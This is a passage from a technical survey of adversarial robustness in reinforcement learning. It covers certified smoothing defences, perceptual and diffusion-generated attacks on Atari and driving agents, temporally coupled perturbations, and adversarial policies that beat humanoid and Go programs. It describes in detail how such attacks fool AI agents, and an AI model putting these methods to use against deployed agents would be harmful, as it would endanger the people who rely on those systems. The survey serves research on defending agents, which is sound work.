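| RoadRunner | 0.05 to 0.25 | 36,200 to 14,001 |
| Walker2d | 0.06 to 0.32 | 4,496 to 4,420 |

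The proof behind these figures assumes the attack is fixed in advance, but this matters little because Kumar and colleagues' result gives the same formula for an attacker who adapts. The sampling is a bigger concern. The RoadRunner experiment used $\sigma=0.05$, so the largest budget is five times $\sigma$. If the certified percentile is the median, the bound at that budget is the reward that all but 3 in 10 million noisy episodes reach, and finding it with 95% confidence would take about 10 million episodes. The published bound also levels off, from 14,163 at a total budget of 0.2 to 14,001 at 0.25, as it would if it were just the lowest score in the sample. The Pong figure is more believable, since about 480 noisy episodes with no score below 18 would support it.

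Smoothing also makes robustness harder to test. An S-DQN agent playing Freeway scored 32 points under ordinary PGD, but only 6.6 under a version of PGD that added the same kind of noise as the agent while computing its gradients. In RoadRunner, the scores were 17,740 and 0.

### Training for larger certificates

Most smoothed policies are trained only to perform well on noisy observations. CAMP, which Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) introduce in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, also trains for a stronger certificate by adding a penalty whenever the best action's Q-value exceeds the runner-up's by too little on a noisy observation. Adding this penalty directly to DQN's loss made the network overestimate its Q-values. CAMP therefore trains a separate reference network in the ordinary way, and the final network learns to imitate its choices while widening the gap between the top two Q-values.

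CAMP was compared with DQN agents trained on noisy observations. This is a fairer baseline than the one Sun and colleagues used, in which the earlier smoothed agents had noise added to their observations only at test time. Each certificate is based on 10,000 games. On CartPole with five frames per observation and $\sigma=0.4$, CAMP doubled the certified average for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains on Atari were smaller, and were clearest at budgets of about 0.04 to 0.25 in a one-round version of Pong and 0.15 to 0.4 in Freeway, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Training with CAMP took roughly twice as long in most tasks.

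Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider gaps between Q-values, but their direct evidence is weak. Over 10,000 games of CartPole, the smallest gap rose from zero to at most 0.0002. Typical gaps may have grown much more, and they would affect the average reward more than the smallest gap would.

### Certifying averages and risk

The bounds so far start from the probability of reaching a threshold. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReCePS, which bounds the average reward directly. Let $p$ now be the distribution of noisy episodes without an attacker and $q$ the distribution with one. A budget on the attack limits how far $q$ can be from $p$ under some measure of distance $D$. ReCePS then looks for the worst distribution within that limit:

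$$\min_q\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim q}[J(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q\,\|\,p)\le\epsilon_D ,$$

where $J(\tau)$ is the total reward of episode $\tau$. This is a convex problem, and its dual form has only two unknown numbers, which the method finds from sampled episodes. The set of permitted distributions includes some that no attacker could produce, so the answer may be too low but never too high, apart from sampling error.

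How much too low the bound is depends on the choice of distance. Shifting normal noise by $\epsilon=\sigma$ changes its distribution by a total variation distance of $2\Phi(0.5)-1=0.38$. If 95% of episodes succeed without the shift, a bound based on this distance guarantees a success rate of only $0.95-0.38=0.57$ with it, compared with 0.74 from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Other distances also give the 0.74 figure. The approach also covers attackers with L1 budgets or a limit on the number of inputs they change.

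An average can hide rare disasters. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended ReCePS to the risk-averse objective

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta J}\big],\qquad\beta<0 .$$

If 95% of episodes earn 100 and the rest earn nothing, the average is 95, but this objective with $\beta=-0.05$ gives 57.5. A more negative $\beta$ gives the bad episodes more weight.

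They trained policies at several levels of risk aversion and certified each one for both the ordinary average and risk-averse objectives. In the lunar lander task, the certified average rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem showed the same pattern. The maintenance problem suggests that risk aversion helps because the policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to stop the repair when the machine is badly worn. A policy that is too risk-averse makes unnecessary repairs.

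Li and colleagues' derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. They justify this by saying that an early change affects everything that follows, but this does not prove that later changes do no more harm. Kumar and colleagues did prove such a result for total L2 budgets, and it can probably fill the gap in that case.

### The budgets on one scale

All these budgets look similar in size to the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used, but theirs limited the change to each input. For all 28,224 inputs together, it matches the L2 budget of 0.168 per decision given earlier, and over 1,000 decisions the total is

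$$0.001\times\sqrt{28{,}224\times1{,}000}\approx5.3 .$$

The largest budget certified for S-DQN in Pong is 0.25, about 21 times smaller than the attacker's total over an episode. That total is still 2.7 if the agent sees one frame instead of four. CAMP's gains on Atari extend to budgets of about 0.4. Even for a single action in Pong, S-DQN's certified radius is 0.104, smaller than the 0.168 that the 2017 attacker could use at every decision. On Walker2d, the usual attack budget of 0.05 for each of 17 inputs comes to 6.5 over 1,000 steps, while S-PPO's largest certified budget is 0.32.

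More noise would enlarge the certificates, but the amount needed would hide the ball from any player. A policy that succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes keeps a guaranteed success rate of 50% up to a total budget of $1.645\sigma$. Raising that budget to 5.3 would require a $\sigma$ of 3.2, more than three times the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

Certificates from interval bounds do much better against faint changes to every pixel. The budget of 1/255 in SA-DQN's Pong certificate corresponds to a total of about 21 on the same scale. But the certificate holds only if the attacker changes no pixel by more than one brightness level, so it gives no guarantee against a bright spot on the screen. S-DQN's total of 0.25 would allow a change of 64 levels to one pixel of one frame, but it gives very little protection against faint noise in every frame.

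A policy may withstand attacks larger than those its certificate covers. When Sun and colleagues let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.05, which allows a total change hundreds of times larger than S-DQN's certificate covers, their RADIAL-based Pong player still had a return of 14 under the most damaging attack they tried. Its worst-case return at this budget is therefore at most 14, and no one has proved that it is above −21.

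## Changes to the input that the defences did not train for

A defence against small norm-bounded changes does not guarantee protection against other changes, and many everyday ones exceed the bound. For example, shifting the whole Pong image sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values by far more than the 1/255 that SA-DQN's certificate covers, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

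### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested DDQN players of Atari games on simple changes of this kind:

- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value $s$ becomes $\alpha s+\beta$.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 block around it.
- Rotation: the picture turns by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
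- Shift: the picture moves by up to two pixels in each direction.
- Perspective: the picture tilts slightly, so that no corner moves by more than three pixels.
- Compression: the picture loses fine detail, as in a heavily compressed image file.

The same rule applies to every frame, so an attacker does not need the network, its loss or the frames that the agent visits. But the strengths of the changes differ between games, so an attacker without access to the agent would have to guess them or find them by trial and error.

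Korkmaz measured how visible each change was with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. It feeds both pictures to an image-recognition network and compares the activations inside it. Let $y^l_{hw}(s)$ be the normalised activations at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, and let $w_l$ be a fixed set of weights for that layer. The distance is

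$$\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(y^l_{hw}(s)-y^l_{hw}(\hat s)\big)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one.

The table compares five of these changes with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that switches the network's action. Each cell gives the loss for an ordinary player, from 0 (none) to 1 (the lowest possible score), with the perceptual distance in brackets.

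| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.98 (0.07) | 0.45 (0.26) | 1.00 (0.61) | 0.93 (0.27) | 0.57 (0.13) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.22) | 0.95 (0.21) | 0.66 (0.10) |
| Blur | 0.98 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.20) |
| Rotation | 1.00 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.03) | 0.99 (0.10) | 0.94 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.10) |
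| Shift | 0.99 (0.05) | 0.87 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.25) | 0.94 (0.09) | 0.62 (0.12) |
| Perspective | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.04) |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the optimised attack, and in JamesBond they did more. Most of them also altered the image less, as measured by perceptual distance, although blur altered it more in BankHeist and TimePilot.

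Some of these changes are probably visible, although Korkmaz calls them visually imperceptible. In Riverraid, the contrast setting was $\alpha=2.4$ and $\beta=-275$. If the software keeps values between 0 and 255, this turns every pixel below 115 black and every pixel above 220 white. A person would notice that, even though its distance of 0.21 is below the attack's 0.27.

### Whether defended players did worse than ordinary ones

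Korkmaz then tested players trained with two defences, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, on BankHeist and Pong. Under rotation, shift and perspective changes at the settings in the table, every player lost at least 98% of what it could lose, with or without a defence. Under blur, the SA-DDQN player of BankHeist lost almost nothing (0.003), while the ordinary player lost 0.98. These results don't show that the defences did harm, but the ordinary player already lost so much at these settings that a defended player could hardly do worse.

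The evidence that defended players do worse comes from a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 brightness levels to every pixel made the defended players' performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary player. The experiment also varied contrast, rotation and compression, and Korkmaz reports that ordinary players were more robust over a wide range of these settings too.

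One objection is that the defences were never guaranteed to withstand such changes. SA-DDQN trains against changes of at most one brightness level per pixel, and even the mildest of these brightness changes is three times as large, so no certificate has failed. Korkmaz replies that the guarantee is then too narrow. Researchers chose norm bounds to represent changes that a person would not notice, and slightly brightening a picture is such a change.

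The objection explains why a defence might not help against brightening, but not why it would make a player worse. An ordinary player has no guarantee of robustness either, yet it kept playing well. The difference matters to anyone choosing between a defended and an ordinary player for use with a camera in changing light.

The brightness result is also hard to reconcile with the attack results described earlier. In Li and colleagues' tests, a RADIAL player of RoadRunner kept about half of its reward under PGD with a budget of 5/255, which allows an attacker to brighten the whole picture by up to five levels. If brightening by 3.1 levels ruins such a player, PGD missed a more damaging change that needs no gradient. The effect of brightening may instead depend on the game.

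An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), suggests a reason for the collapse. Korkmaz computed the smallest changes that switched a player's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, and used a Fourier transform to split them into broad and fine patterns. The changes contained more of the broad patterns for SA-DDQN players than for ordinary players. Uniform brightening is the broadest pattern possible, so a defence that shifts sensitivity towards broad patterns could make brightening more harmful. This link is only plausible, because the experiment did not test brightening.

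All these changes switched the action even though they stayed within the 1/255 limit used to train SA-DDQN. A valid certificate rules that out, so the changes must have occurred at decisions that the bounds did not certify.

### Realistic frames from a diffusion model

Brightening and rotation leave the game's content intact, and a defence that cleans up its input can partly undo them. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack, SHIFT, that changes the content. In a driving simulator, for instance, it can erase the pedestrians at a crossing while the rest of the picture looks normal.

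SHIFT relies on a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by starting from noise and removing the noise in steps. The attacker trains it on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, two further adjustments steer each step:

- A gradient moves the frame towards one that provokes a bad action for the true state, as in the corrected critic-guided attack.
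- An autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary frames, moves the frame away from anything that it reproduces badly. This keeps the picture realistic.

One version, SHIFT-O, bases each false frame on what has really happened. The other, SHIFT-I, bases it on the false frames that the victim has already seen, so it builds a consistent imaginary episode. A car might appear to have passed the crossing before it gets there.

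The table shows the average reward over ten episodes when SHIFT altered every frame. The defences DP-DQN and DMBP use their own diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame. Without an attack, the ordinary DQN player scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Player | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
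| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

In Pong, the defences made almost no difference. In Freeway, most of them preserved more than half of the usual score, so the paper's claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences is too strong for that game. In the driving simulator, the undefended DQN scored 9.8 under SHIFT-O, higher than SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, which scored between 0.9 and 5.4. This resembles Korkmaz's finding that a defence can make an agent perform worse, but the defended agents may also have been weaker without an attack.

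Norm-bounded attacks did much less damage to the diffusion-based defences than the SHIFT attacks did. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29 points under both PGD and PA-AD with a budget of 15/255, compared with 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. It scored 27.2 when the image was rotated by one degree and 26.8 when it was shifted by one pixel. The paper concludes that the earlier attacks rarely change an image's meaning, so a denoiser can recover the original.

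SHIFT-O's frames had a perceptual distance of only 0.0008 from the true ones, lower than for PGD with a budget of 1/255. But the measure averages over all positions, so it barely changes when an attack erases a pedestrian, who fills a small part of the picture but is what the driver most needs to see.

SHIFT also breaks CAR-DQN's consistency assumption, because the false frame can have a different best action. For example, if the frame hides a pedestrian on a crossing, a human driver would drive on too. Training the network to react less to its input therefore cannot solve this problem. The agent would need other information, such as a second sensor or a memory of the pedestrians in earlier frames. Memory could expose SHIFT-O, since people do not vanish between frames, but SHIFT-I can falsify the earlier frames as well.

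The attack is demanding because the attacker needs access to the victim's policy, its defences and the true state at every moment, as well as a diffusion model trained for that environment. It was also considerably weaker when SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the frames, and DMBP scored 31 in Freeway under that condition.

### Errors that persist over time

A second kind of change stays within the usual budget but follows a pattern over time. Most defences train against an attacker who may push a reading up at one step and down at the next, whereas real errors often persist. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, modelled this with a second limit. If $\eta_t$ is the change at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

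$$\|\eta_t\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\eta_{t+1}-\eta_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so the error in a reading takes at least ten steps to go from $+\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the second limit has no effect.

In the experiments, a trained attacker could do more damage to a robust policy under the extra rule than without it. Against WocaR-PPO, the attack worked best at $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and became weaker as Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit. The rule can only remove options, so the strongest unrestricted attacker must do at least as much damage as the strongest restricted one. The trained attacker probably did better under the rule because it had fewer strategies to search and found the good ones sooner. A steady push to one side is a good strategy against a walking robot, and the WocaR robot tended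 to fall sideways. Earlier tests with unrestricted attackers had therefore overestimated how robust these policies were.

Their defence, GRAD, extends ATLA's training against a learned adversary. Instead of using only the latest opponent, GRAD keeps every policy and every attacker it has trained, and repeats four steps:

1. Play all the stored policies against all the stored attackers and record the rewards.
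2. Find the equilibrium of this smaller game, a mixture of policies and a mixture of attackers from which neither side gains by switching.
3. Train a new policy against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of policies.
4. Add both to the collection.

In the earlier example of an attacker who may swap "high" and "low", the collection would soon contain both an attacker who swaps them and one who does not, so GRAD could find the stable mixture instead of cycling. Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in tasks with a fixed length and a finite number of actions, provided that each round of training comes close to the best response. The proof does not cover robots with continuous motor commands, and in the worst case the algorithm has to add every possible policy to the collection before it reaches the equilibrium.

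On five simulated robots, GRAD earned on average 45% more reward than the strongest earlier defence under temporally coupled attacks. It also did well under ordinary attacks and did not lose much reward without an attack. Part of the advantage may come from longer training, since GRAD used 10 or 20 million steps while the ATLA baselines used 2 or 10 million. Liang and colleagues have not yet applied GRAD to policies that take images as input.

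### Opponents that make legal moves

The defences against altered observations give no guarantee against a hostile opponent who makes only legal moves, because there is no difference between $s$ and $\hat s$ for a norm to limit.

In one game from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a line that another humanoid defends. The runner had learned by self-play, against earlier versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it with PPO for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for the normal one, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

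To find out why, they hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's observations of it at a typical starting position. The blind runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time, although it lost to the normal blocker more often than before. The new blocker's pose had therefore worked as an adversarial input. A blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

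The obvious defence, training the runner against this blocker, cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. Including normal opponents in the training largely avoided this. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, they found new blockers that won at least as often as the first one, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The training had apparently removed one weakness and left another. This is still some progress, because tripping requires physical contact.

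### Attempts to defend Go programs

These humanoids were not especially skilled, so greater skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with a search through future moves. It plays better when it examines more positions per move, called visits, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

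Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The next version got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo often predicted a win with more than 99% confidence until just before the capture. The adversary lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the technique from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

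KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then failed, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence over a longer period and tried two others. They trained new adversaries against each of the three.

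| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

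The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. All the other adversaries used rings again, with differences in shape that a human would find unimportant. Convolutional networks are not the whole explanation for the weakness, because the vision transformer, a different type of network, lost to the same strategy. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

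The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But it needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding varied attacks might improve this defence. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training with a growing population of opponents, as GRAD does for robots.

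Go should be an easy case for defences. The opponent can only place a stone or pass. Perfect play also cannot be exploited, so a program does not have to give up skill to become robust. An agent that acts on camera images faces a far larger range of possible inputs.

### How robust methods coped with other shifts in 2026

A policy can also meet new physics, delays or scenery without an attacker. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. Its library contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, and its tests cover 273 combinations of a type of change and its strength, including changes to observations, actions, physics, timing and the appearance of the task. Some of the robust algorithms train against altered observations, as ATLA does, and others vary the physics during training.

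Robust methods scored higher than standard ones at every strength of shift, on a scale set by two fixed reference returns for each task. Their advantage fell from 10.3 points under the mildest quarter of the shifts to 5.1 under the strongest. Part of this decline may simply reflect lower scores overall, since a shift that halves every score also halves the gap between them. Even so, these methods add fewer points for a designer who needs a policy to withstand severe shifts.

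Chen and colleagues also found that a method's stated target did not reliably predict where it would do best. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the environment, a version of SAC trained with random physics led under changed physics, its target, and also under delays. ATLA with the extra penalty on sensitivity led under altered observations, its target, and also under altered actions. The methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data showed less of a pattern, and most gained little over the standard algorithm they were built on. The rankings also reflect the underlying algorithms, because some methods build on SAC and others on PPO.

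Combined shifts were harder to handle than any single one. Chen and colleagues took the best method of each type, ATLA with the penalty and a smoothing method called RORL, and changed several things at once on Hopper and on a robot arm that pushes an object. Both methods scored less than half of their normal score. On Hopper, delays alone lowered the score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes the robot fall. On the arm, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter.

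The last test used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, so it learned by imitation rather than from a reward. At the strongest settings, it kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% under blurred images. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. Much milder brightening had severely reduced the performance of Korkmaz's defended Atari agents.
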